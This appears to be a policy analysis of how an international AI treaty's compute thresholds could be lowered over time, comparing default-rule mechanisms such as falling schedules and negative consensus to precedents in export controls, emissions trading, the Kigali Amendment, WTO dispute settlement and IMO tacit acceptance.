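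Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In a June 2026 backgrounder, SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that Russia has been vetoing new items and that several major proposals have failed since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members cannot easily remove it. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that any attempt would need a unanimous vote, including Russia's.

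EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls progress "effectively stalled", with quantum technology, advanced chipmaking tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) most affected. That is a little too strong for the arrangement as a whole, since the export control groups still made incremental updates to their lists in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on its latest annual meeting also reports new guidance for companies and technical briefings for outside states. Parties to a deadlocked compute treaty might similarly agree on how to count FLOP but not on how many to allow.

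Members that wanted tighter controls adopted them separately. According to CSIS, the first measures of 2024 came in February, when France imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. The United Kingdom followed in March and Canada in June. Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway introduced or expanded controls between July and October, though not all on the same technologies. In September the United States added its own controls, with a licence exception that gave countries with equivalent controls easier access to American goods. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies the exception covered.

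In 2025 the EU turned many of these national controls into common ones when the Commission added quantum computers and other technologies to the EU's list. Holland High Tech (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, describes this as the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* explains that the Commission still relied on commitments that member states had made, as Wassenaar members, to control items not yet on the multilateral lists.

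The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports a further update that again uses such commitments and adds chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. According to AEB's *Check your material master*, the EU published the update on 19 November 2026 and it took effect the next day.

EU member states keep national dual-use control lists alongside the common EU list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that, under EU law, the Commission publishes the national lists and a member state may then require a licence to export items on another member's list. An AI treaty could adapt this procedure by having parties register their lower national thresholds, so that other parties could refuse to host a run that the developer's home country forbids.

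The Wassenaar experience is fairly encouraging for the rule, since one state's veto did not stop the others from acting. But they acted slowly, with France's controls coming about two years after the invasion and the EU's common controls more than three. Some of that delay had nothing to do with Russia, since adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years anyway, according to CSIS. With threefold gains each year, a frozen compute threshold would loosen 27-fold in three years.

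Cooperation had also weakened by 2026. SIPRI cites reports that the US Department of Commerce restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025, and it finds that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. Proposals for a replacement group have attracted little support.

A consensus requirement can also stop negotiations on a new rule from starting. In November 2026, a conference on conventional weapons in Geneva failed to open negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

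### What one party's lower limit achieves

An export control takes effect abroad, because it withholds something that foreign buyers want. A lower national limit on training restrains only the training that the state can reach with its own laws. Suppose party *i* sets its limit at *n*ᵢ and the treaty's number is *N*. The largest run that any party allows is then

max(*n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ),

which equals *N* as long as a single party keeps to the treaty's number. In a treaty with fifty parties, forty-nine could go lower without changing it.

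How much a lower limit in one country helps depends on the kind of harm. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a country that cuts its own emissions reduces the damage even if nobody follows. MIRI's concern is that one sufficiently capable system, built anywhere, could be catastrophic, so the limit that counts is the most permissive party's. A lower limit elsewhere can still help. If every large run carries some risk, fewer runs mean less risk, and a leading country that holds back may delay the most dangerous runs, though perhaps not for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that a pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years.

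In the five-year case, a party that wants to preserve the ban's original effect has to divide its own limit by three every year. By the fifth year, that limit is below the treaty's monitoring threshold, so the party would have to find some of the runs it forbids without help from the treaty's inspectors. A developer in a country that still applies the treaty's number could then train with 243 times as much computation as the party allows.

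Developers can respond by training abroad. They may not even have to move staff, because they can rent chips in another country through a cloud provider. The state with the lower threshold could forbid its own companies to do this, but not their foreign competitors. States have had similar problems with export controls. CSIS quotes Norway's view that effective control is "dependent on as many countries as possible" introducing the same rules. It also reports a complaint by Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, that goods controlled in one EU country could move freely to another and be exported from there.

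The tightening party also bears the burden of its restraint alone, since its companies give up products that competitors can still develop. CITES addresses a milder form of this problem in the trade in sturgeon, the source of caviar. When several countries share a stock and one of them voluntarily cuts its quota, a CITES resolution recommends that the others' quotas stay the same. The other countries do not have to match the cut, but they should not take the fish it spares. A compute threshold offers no such protection because it limits the size of each run and not the number of runs, so developers elsewhere could take over all the business that the cautious country gives up.

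### Using the chip supply to bind others

A group of cautious states could extend its lower limit to others if it controlled something they need. The supply of AI chips is unusually concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. If the governments with authority over these companies agreed on a lower threshold, they could allow chip sales only to countries that adopted it. The American licence exception of 2024 already favours countries with equivalent controls, although it concerns exports rather than training limits.

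Under MIRI's draft, the presumption is that parties will refuse AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty and approve chip sales to each other. A coalition that used the chip supply to press for a lower limit would have to withhold chips from parties that were obeying the treaty. The presumption of approval does not oblige anyone to sell, but a party denied chips could fairly object that it was being punished for keeping its promises, and it might bring a trade claim. A stricter-measures clause that explicitly covered exports would be most useful in this situation.

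Withholding chips would also work slowly, because a country would keep the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips have a useful life of only a few years, so an embargo would gradually reduce the target's capacity. But effective drift could outpace the loss. At a threefold yearly gain, a country that lost half its chips over three years could still train more capable models than it could at the start.

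The coalition would also have to hold together. Members of the US Congress have introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to work with partner countries on applying American restrictions to their chipmaking equipment exports. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect such an effort to fail unless Washington resumes negotiations with its partners. The target can also retaliate, as China has done by restricting critical mineral exports in response to American technology controls and tariffs. China has a growing chip industry, and the United States is home to Nvidia. Pressure through the chip supply is therefore most likely to work on smaller states that depend on imports, but under MIRI's draft only the United States and China can block a lower number.

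## The number falls on a schedule unless a vote stops it

A treaty can list future reductions to the ban threshold in its text. The threshold then falls on fixed dates unless a party that wants to stop it wins a vote. Parties that want a tight limit don't need to reach agreement again each time methods improve.

One argument for this rule is that governments consent to every reduction in advance, since they can read the future numbers before they sign and a parliament that ratifies the treaty approves them all at once. If the reductions match the gains in efficiency, a schedule stays closer to what they agreed to than a fixed number does, because it permits the same capability in the fifth year as in the first. Developers also know years ahead what limit they will face.

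People who draft compute treaties generally expect that thresholds will need lowering as methods improve. Deadlock also does less damage under a schedule, because the threshold still falls when the parties can't agree. Those who want an exception have to build a majority for it.

### What AI proposals provide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the same number as MIRI's. The treaty summary says its thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The draft provides for a review conference in Geneva at least once a year and makes a future agency responsible for adjusting the thresholds, but it sets no schedule for doing so. Its article on revision does not say what vote a change needs. Another article preserves each state's right to regulate systems below the thresholds, so the stricter-measures clause has a precedent in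 an AI proposal.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) comes closer to an automatic rule. It suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. This would respond to sudden efficiency gains better than a fixed schedule, but somebody would still have to run the tests and choose the new number.

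Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that most other proposals rely on periodic review. The most frequent review they report is from Heim and Koessler, who suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. No AI proposal appears to include a dated series of reductions or a vote to stop a reduction, so this section borrows both by analogy, mainly from environmental law.

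### How fast the number has to fall

If the threshold starts at *T*₀ and falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ / *r*^*t*.

If methods improve *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years this threshold allows what *T*₀ × (*g*/*r*)^*t* FLOP would have allowed at the start. It keeps its original effect only when *r* equals *g*. The table applies two rates to a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP, assuming methods improve threefold a year.

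| Years | Ban if it falls threefold a year | Time for 16 H100s to reach that ban | Ban if it falls twofold a year | Permitted capability under twofold cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 730 days | 10^24 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 243 days | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 6.3 × 10^22 | 5.1 times |
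| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 3.1 × 10^22 | 7.6 times |

Threefold annual cuts therefore only keep pace, denying developers nothing but further growth. But after about 2.1 years the ban threshold would fall below 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's separate limit on further training of older models. After about 4.2 years it would fall below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit runs that nobody has to declare. By the fifth year, an unmonitored cluster of legal size could exceed the ban threshold within days.

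Twofold cuts let the permitted capability grow 7.6-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold under a frozen number. However, the drafters have to choose *r* before they know *g*, and estimates of *g* differ widely. If methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, threefold cuts would leave about 4 percent of the original capability after five years. If methods improved sixfold a year, the same cuts would still let the permitted capability grow 32-fold.

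Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule with a constant rate would fall behind after such a jump and would not catch up by itself.

The cuts are unlikely to slow these gains much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many of a catalogue of past innovations could still have been discovered under various compute caps, and concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Negotiators who want a lower *g*, and therefore a more gradual schedule, have to rely on the treaty's limits on research.

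### The verification floor

A limit that inspectors cannot check restrains only the parties that obey it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well verification holds up as violations require less computation. They expect it to hold up fairly well for chips in monitored facilities, because inspectors check each chip individually. Tracking new chips should also remain feasible because so few factories make them, but finding hidden clusters is the weak point.

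Satellites can mostly find facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need cooling plants that look unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

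Drafters could turn such findings into a floor, a number below which the schedule does not go. Suppose inspectors might miss a cluster of *n* chips for *d* seconds, and each chip performs *s* operations per second. The largest run they might miss is then

*F* = *n* × *s* × *d*.

For 100 H100s running at full speed for half a year, *F* is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's ban. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. If the floor depended on satellites alone, a ban at 10^24 FLOP could not be lowered. Scher and colleagues accept this difficulty and also rely on other methods, including sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. If those methods bring nearly all existing chips into declared facilities at the start, and inspectors track every new one, *n* becomes much smaller.

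A simpler choice is to put the floor at the monitoring threshold, so that the treaty bans only runs that must be declared. Threefold annual cuts would reach that floor, 10^22 FLOP, after 4.2 years. The capability permitted under the ban would then start rising again, reaching 2.4 times its original level by the end of the fifth year. A floor keeps the rule checkable, but runs below it may still be unsafe.

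The alternative is to lower the other limits together with the ban. That would also work only for a while, because the 16-chip limit would soon shrink to a single chip. After five years the monitoring threshold would be 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in half a day. Inspectors would then have to approve small experiments at universities. As an intermediate measure against developers who spread a run over many small clusters, Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed.

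Scher and colleagues suggest a staged option for the treaty's first weeks. Parties would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following thirty days, so the duty would expand with inspectors' ability to find violations. Later cuts to the chip limit could likewise take effect only once inspectors had shown in trials that they could find clusters of the new size. There is a precedent in arms control, since the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

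A schedule can run longer if it starts from a higher limit. Two proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten set their bans at 10^27 FLOP, and yearly threefold cuts would take 6.3 years to lower that limit to 10^24. But such a treaty would at first permit a thousand times as much computation as one that started at 10^24. Slower progress would help more. If research limits held *g* to 1.6, a matching schedule could run for almost ten years before it lowered MIRI's ban to 10^22.

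### Who can stop the schedule

The drafters may choose a rate that proves far too fast, so they need a way to stop the cuts. The rule for stopping them largely decides where the threshold ends up. Suppose again that the cautious party wants 10^23 FLOP and the permissive party wants 10^25, with a ban that starts at 10^24. Suppose also, at first, that methods do not improve.

If either party can halt the schedule alone, the permissive party does so before the first cut, and the threshold doesn't change. If both must agree to halt, the cautious party refuses until the threshold is near its ideal. Two yearly cuts bring the ban threshold to 1.1 × 10^23. A third would take it well below what even the cautious party wants, so both parties then vote to stop. The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 followed a similar rule, since a single veto in the Security Council could defeat any attempt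 to prevent it.

Both results change if methods improve. With threefold gains a year, a permissive party that can halt the cuts alone does so for about two years, until the frozen number permits as much as it wants. It then has a reason to let the cuts resume, because further drift would go past its ideal. The schedule therefore limits the drift even when one party can stop the cuts. If both parties must agree to a halt, threefold annual cuts only hold the number's effect at 10^24, so the cautious party never reaches its ideal and never votes to halt. It reaches its ideal only if the cuts outpace the gains, which takes 5.7 years with twofold gains a year.

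A treaty with more parties allows many intermediate rules. If a halt needs *k* votes, the threshold falls until the *k*-th most permissive party wants it to stop. The table assumes small cuts, no progress in methods, and nine parties whose ideal thresholds are evenly spaced between 10^23 and 10^25 on a logarithmic scale.

| Votes needed to halt | Party whose ideal decides | Where a ban that starts at 10^24 ends up |
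|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Most permissive | 10^24 |
| 5 of 9 | Middle | 10^24 |
| 6 of 9 | Fourth most cautious | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| 7 of 9 | Third most cautious | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| 9 of 9 | Most cautious | 10^23 |

In this example, a simple majority stops the cuts at once only because the middle party wants the starting number. If the treaty started at 10^25, the same majority would let the threshold fall to 10^24. Parties can work this out before they sign, so a cautious state gains little from a steep schedule if, in return, it agrees to make the cuts easy to stop.

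MIRI's Executive Council begins with two members, so a decision can require either one vote or both. A pause that expires would be a compromise. For example, either member could stop the cuts for a year but would need the other's consent to extend the pause. If the permissive party did this one year in every three, the ban threshold would fall ninefold in three years instead of 27-fold. With threefold annual efficiency gains, the permitted capability would triple in that time.

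The treaty must also state what happens when the pause ends. If the threshold returns to its original schedule, developers face two years of cuts at once, a ninefold drop. If the cuts resume from the frozen threshold, each pause permanently loosens the schedule. Returning to the original schedule protects the treaty better, but the large drop would give the party that paused a strong motive to seek another delay.

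### The EU emissions cap

The EU's Emissions Trading System shows how two decades of politics can affect a falling limit. Since 2005 it has capped greenhouse gases from power stations, factories and some transport. Companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can trade allowances. The cap falls every year by a "linear reduction factor", a percentage of a fixed baseline, so the cuts are equal in tonnes and eventually bring the cap to zero, unlike the formula for *T*(*t*), which never reaches zero.

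The cap fell by 1.7 percent a year until 2020 and by 2.2 percent a year from 2021, according to *Q&A*, a guide to the system on the website Carbon Brief (Dwyer, 2026). A 2023 reform raised the rate to 4.3 percent for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4 percent from 2028. Emissions in the covered sectors have halved since the system began.

In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to slow the cuts to 3.7 percent a year from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) explains that the current rate would take the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than EU climate law requires. Agence Europe, a news agency, reports that under the proposal the covered plants would reach almost full decarbonisation around 2048 instead of 2039. The environmental group WWF estimates that the slower cuts would add 2 billion tonnes of emissions.

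Parliament's environment committee voted 54 to 31 in December for a different slowdown in four stages, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). The rate starts at 3.8 percent a year in 2031 and falls to 3.7 in 2034, 2.7 in 2036 and 1.7 in 2039. The full Parliament still had to vote, and governments were negotiating their own position.

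The rule for halting the cap's decline explains much of this outcome. Changing the rate means amending the EU's emissions trading directive, which requires a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, at least 15 of the 27. Italy had called for suspending the whole system, and Dwyer reports that ten countries, including Italy, called it an "existential risk" for key industries. Spain, the Netherlands and five others opposed weakening it. If a single government could halt the decline, Italy could have done so. Instead, both proposed versions still cut the cap every year, though more slowly than current law.

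The Commission's proposal also contains a default. It would let companies use some international carbon credits from 2036, but if good credits prove unavailable, the yearly cut reverts from 1.7 to 2.7 percent, according to ICAP, an international forum on emissions trading. An AI treaty could likewise set two rates in advance, with the faster one applying if tests of newly trained models showed that efficiency was still improving quickly. Scher and colleagues expect supervised runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to give the technical body some evidence of such progress.

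Several things that sustain the emissions cap would be hard to reproduce for compute. Courts enforce EU law against member states. Allowance auctions raised about €43 billion in 2025, most of which goes to governments. Companies that find the cap too tight can buy allowances, and many receive some for free. A ban on large training runs has no equivalent to these allowances, because a developer who bought the right to exceed the limit would create the kind of system the treaty exists to prevent.

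### The Kigali schedule

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is closer in form, since it is a treaty between nearly all the world's governments. It extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Most developed countries had to cut their production and consumption to 90 percent of a baseline in 2019 and 60 percent in 2024, and must reach 30 percent in 2029, 20 percent in 2034 and 15 percent in 2036. China and most developing countries froze theirs in 2024 and have until 2045 to reach 20 percent. India and nine others, including Iran and Saudi Arabia, must freeze theirs in 2028 and reach 15 percent in 2047.

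No single party can halt these cuts. The parties agreed to review the available technology in 2022 and every five years after that, and to consider whether the last group needs to defer its freeze by two years. That deferral requires a collective decision.

The schedule has held partly because manufacturers already had substitutes for many uses or could develop them in the long intervals between cuts. A multilateral fund pays much of developing countries' cost of switching. From 2033, parties must ban trade in HFCs with states that have not joined, which gives those states a reason to join. The evidence is still limited because the steepest reductions have yet to take effect.

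The refrigerant limit for most developed countries falls sixfold between 2019 and 2036, whereas a compute threshold that falls threefold a year does so in about 20 months. The compute schedule is less harsh than this comparison suggests, because better training methods can substitute for compute. A developer whose limit falls as fast as efficiency improves can still train a model as capable as the first year's. But it gives up the growth in capability it would otherwise have had, which a government may value far more than a refrigerant.

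Financial help and trade measures could carry over to a compute treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the export controls they propose would put pressure on non-members. Kigali's separate timetables are a worse model, because the largest legal training run anywhere would be whatever the slowest schedule allowed.

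## A proposed number takes effect unless the parties reject it

A schedule commits the parties to numbers they chose before anyone knew how fast methods would improve. Under another default rule, someone can propose a new threshold after seeing the evidence, and it takes effect on a set date unless the parties reject it. A party that does nothing counts as consenting. The rule's strength depends on how many parties must object to stop a proposal.

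Under the strongest version of this rule, which trade lawyers call negative consensus, a proposal fails only if every party, including those that like it, agrees to reject it. No single government could then freeze a compute threshold while methods improve, but governments could still stop a proposal they all thought mistaken. Nobody seems to have suggested negative consensus for AI thresholds, so the case for it rests on an analogy with the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have used it in trade disputes since 1995.

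### How losing states lost their veto

The WTO grew out of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When one government accused another of breaking the rules, a panel of independent experts usually reported on the case. The report had no legal force until GATT's members adopted it by consensus, so the losing state, as a member, could block it. According to *GATT disputes*, a history by the WTO secretariat, GATT produced 136 such reports between 1948 and 1995. The members adopted 96 of them, or 71 percent. The losing state blocked 28, about one in five, and most of the remaining 12 never came up for adoption.

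The losing party's veto did less damage than one might expect, because governments that bring complaints themselves have a reason to let some rulings against them stand. A blocked report could also be adopted later. *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law* (Raghavan, 1989) reported that the United States had just blocked one panel report for the fifth time. The panel had found that American law discriminated against imported goods in patent cases. The members eventually adopted the report, as the WTO's *Reports* list shows.

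Adoption became much rarer in GATT's last years, when governments were bringing more cases than ever. From 1990 to 1995 the members adopted only 11 of 27 reports, a lower rate than in any earlier period except the late 1950s. In October 1993 the head of GATT warned that disputes were multiplying while settlements were becoming rarer, according to Raghavan (1993). The largest traders were the main obstacle to adoption. Of the 40 reports never adopted, the European Economic Community was the respondent in 19 and the United States in 13.

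The WTO kept the panels but reversed the default. Under Article 16.4 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding, members adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party to the dispute appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. The winner would have to join that consensus, and it has no reason to. No WTO report appears ever to have been rejected this way. But Howse explains in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that a losing state can now stall a report by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body.

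Nobody has used the right of rejection in three decades, so it hardly restrains the panels. The governments that created the procedure knew they were giving up a good deal of control. They limited the risk by scheduling a review of the whole procedure after four years, according to Hudec's *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*. A compute treaty could likewise introduce negative consensus for a trial period.

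### What a compute treaty would have to add

A trade panel starts work when a government complains, and it deals only with that complaint. A compute treaty would have to specify who may propose a number, and under negative consensus this matters more than anything else. In the two-party example, the cautious party wants a ban at 10^23 FLOP, the permissive party wants 10^25, and the current number is 10^24. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of numbers that party *i* likes at least as well as the current one. A proposal *x* can pass under ordinary consensus only if

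*x* ∈ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂,

so it has to suit both parties. Under negative consensus it can pass if

*x* ∈ *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂,

so it has to suit only one of them. The two parties' ranges, 22 to 24 and 24 to 26 on the logarithmic scale, share only the current number, so consensus allows no change. Negative consensus allows everything from 22 to 26, a ten-thousandfold range.

If the parties themselves could propose numbers, the cautious party would propose 10^23 and the permissive party could not block it. The permissive party would then propose 10^25, which the cautious party could not block either. The threshold would change by a factor of 100 with each new proposal. A workable treaty therefore has to give the right to propose to someone else, or at least limit how often anyone can use it.

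The technical body is the obvious candidate to propose the number, and Article XIII of MIRI's draft would give it evidence to work from. The article would let the body require tests of models that developers have trained under the treaty, partly to find out whether the thresholds need revising. The tests might also reveal new ways of prompting an old model that make it much more capable without further training.

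Officials of the technical body would run these tests, and the parties might see only a summary of the results. This would protect developers' secrets but make a proposed number harder to challenge. Under negative consensus, a government has to persuade every other party to reject the number, so it needs to know how the body arrived at it. The treaty could require the body to publish its method and enough of its data for others to repeat the calculation.

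The parties also need time to respond. If they had 60 days, as at the WTO, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would let developers do about 20 percent more with the compute allowed under the old number by the end of that period. Since a unanimous rejection is very unlikely, the period would mainly give governments time to point out errors and developers time to change their plans. Training runs can last for months, so the treaty would also have to state whether a run that began under the old number may finish.

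### A judgment and a new law

The analogy with trade disputes has a serious weakness. A trade panel applies rules that governments have already agreed on, and in its report it tells one government to change its conduct. Later panels take earlier reports into account, but each report concerns one dispute. A new compute threshold is closer to legislation because it binds every party at once and settles a question the treaty left open.

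WTO members accepted automatic judgments but kept their vetoes over new rules, which they still make by consensus in practice even though their founding agreement provides for votes. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that consensus favours the existing rules and can leave members unable to correct a legal interpretation they disagree with. A compute treaty with negative consensus would require the same governments to give up a veto they have kept in trade, on a subject that matters more to their security.

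Whoever writes the proposals would hold most of the power. In the two-party example, the technical body could choose any number from 10^22 to 10^26 with one proposal and go beyond that range with a second. If it first lowered the ban to 10^22, the permissive party would then prefer any higher number up to 10^28 and would refuse to join in rejecting it. The body could therefore reach 10^28 in two steps, even though both parties would have rejected that number at the start.

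Drafters can reduce the technical body's power by having it apply a rule that governments agreed on in advance, much as a court applies law. The treaty might state, for example, that the ban should always permit models as capable as those that 10^24 FLOP could train when the treaty took effect. The body would then measure how many times more efficient training methods had become and divide 10^24 by that factor. This is probably the most defensible way to use negative consensus for a threshold.

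The body would still have considerable discretion. Excluding estimates for catching up with a known level of capability, the central estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.6-fold to about ninefold, so after one year the body could defend any number from 6.3 × 10^23 down to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty could also forbid the body to change the number by more than, say, threefold in a year, which would limit the damage from a bad estimate.

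Trade panels have another safeguard that would be hard to copy in a compute treaty. Each panel decides one case and then dissolves, and under GATT the panellists came most often from smaller economies such as Switzerland and New Zealand. The same technical body would write every compute proposal. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China appoint the body's head by consensus for a four-year term, so either could respond to unwelcome proposals by refusing to agree on a successor.

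### How many objections should stop a proposal

A treaty can let fewer than all of its parties block a proposed number. The table uses the nine parties from the discussion of schedules, whose ideal bans range from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The technical body proposes the tightest ban that it expects to survive, and each party objects if it prefers the current one. The last column assumes two years of deadlock during which efficiency triples each year, making the frozen ban nine times looser. Its numbers are in FLOP at starting efficiency, so the actual threshold after two years is a ninth of each.

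| Objections that stop a proposal | Tightest ban that survives at the start | Tightest ban that survives after two years of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | No change | No change |
| 3 of 9 | No change | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 of 9 | No change | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 of 9 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 9 of 9 | 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

If three objections can block a proposal, the body cannot tighten the ban at first. After two years, most parties think the ban is too loose, so the body can restore almost exactly its original effect. If blocking takes five or more objections, the body could use the ban's loosening over time to set the threshold far below the middle party's ideal of 10^24. It has the same advantage as a school superintendent who proposes a budget to voters who face a poor fallback if they reject it. A clear standard in the treaty becomes more important as the number of objections required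 rises.

The European Union uses a rule close to six of nine to police government deficits. Before 2011, sanctions under its Stability and Growth Pact needed a qualified majority of governments in favour. Governments were reluctant to punish each other, and in 2003 they declined to act against France and Germany. Baerg and Hallerberg, in *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact*, found that member states also weakened the European Commission's role in monitoring budgets by changing its reports, and that powerful states did so most successfully.

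The "six-pack" reform of 2011 reversed the voting rule. A sanction that the Commission recommends against a euro-area government takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'* (2014) traces the change to the pact's weak performance before the debt crisis. Seng and Biesenbender (2012) predicted that it would greatly strengthen the Commission against governments that broke the rules. Seikel (2016) likewise argued that an apparently technical change had shifted the balance of power between the Commission and the member states.

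These studies concern who holds power, but reverse voting has been less effective at producing actual sanctions. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal failed to correct their deficits, the Commission recommended fines of zero and the other governments let this stand. No euro-area country appears to have paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Reverse voting makes it hard for governments to stop a sanction once the Commission recommends it, but it does not make the Commission recommend one. It also gives governments more reason to pressure the Commission beforehand. A technical body would face similar pressure, especially under MIRI's draft, where the members of the Executive Council fund its regular budget.

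The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a milder rule called tacit acceptance. Amendments to its early conventions took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted them. As more states joined, an amendment could need more acceptances than the convention had needed to enter into force, and IMO acknowledges that this caused long delays. Most of the governments that had not yet accepted an amendment had no objection to it and were just slow to respond.

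Under tacit acceptance, a party that doesn't object to an amendment is treated as consenting to it. For MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, a committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and sets a date. The amendment takes effect unless at least a third of the parties, or parties whose fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records a typical case, a change to the rules on ships' garbage that drew no objections and entered into force in August 2005.

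Tacit acceptance has been the IMO's normal practice for 50 years, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). In October 2025, however, governments disagreed over whether to use it for a costly package on shipping emissions. BIMCO, a shipping association, values tacit acceptance because companies know the date of a new rule at least 16 months ahead. That would be a long wait for a compute threshold, because with threefold yearly gains, the old threshold would become more than four times as loose in that time.

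Tacit acceptance would also do little for parties that disagree, because it begins with a two-thirds vote in favour. It is a remedy for slow ratification. Even when an amendment takes effect, it does not bind a government that objected in time. In shipping, this leaves some vessels under the old rules, but in a compute treaty, a single party outside the new limit would keep the largest legal training run as large as before.

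The tonnage test would also need a substitute. Drafters might count each party's share of the world's AI chips, so that a new threshold could not take effect against the wishes of the countries it would affect most. But the United States probably hosts more than half of that capacity, so this test would give it a veto.

### The 90-day clause

The draft AI treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a rule of this kind. This draft differs from the agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. Under Article XIV of the draft, any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. An amendment to the main text normally needs every party's acceptance. But if the treaty's Executive Council recommends a proposal to all the parties, the proposal passes unless one of them rejects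 it within 90 days.

The clause's only change is to count silence as acceptance, so a busy or indifferent government no longer holds up a new number. That would help in a treaty with a hundred parties. A government that opposes the number can still stop it by sending a letter, so every party keeps its veto. This is also true in the first row of the table, where two years of drift produce no change. A proposal also needs the Council's recommendation to reach the 90-day stage.

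The 90-day clause may not govern thresholds. The same article allows the technical secretariat, with a majority vote of the Executive Council, to change definitions and methods of implementation, including those for the treaty's article on training. If the FLOP thresholds count as definitions or methods, a Council majority could lower the level at which training is banned despite a minority's objections. That would break a deadlock much more effectively than the 90-day clause, and the draft should specify which procedure applies.

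The wording of the clause closely follows Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a simpler procedure for technical changes. Scher and colleagues mention that article as language they could add to MIRI's agreement. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, the head of the convention's organisation evaluates a proposal within 60 days. If the Executive Council then recommends the proposal, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days. However, an objection under the convention only sends the proposal to a conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

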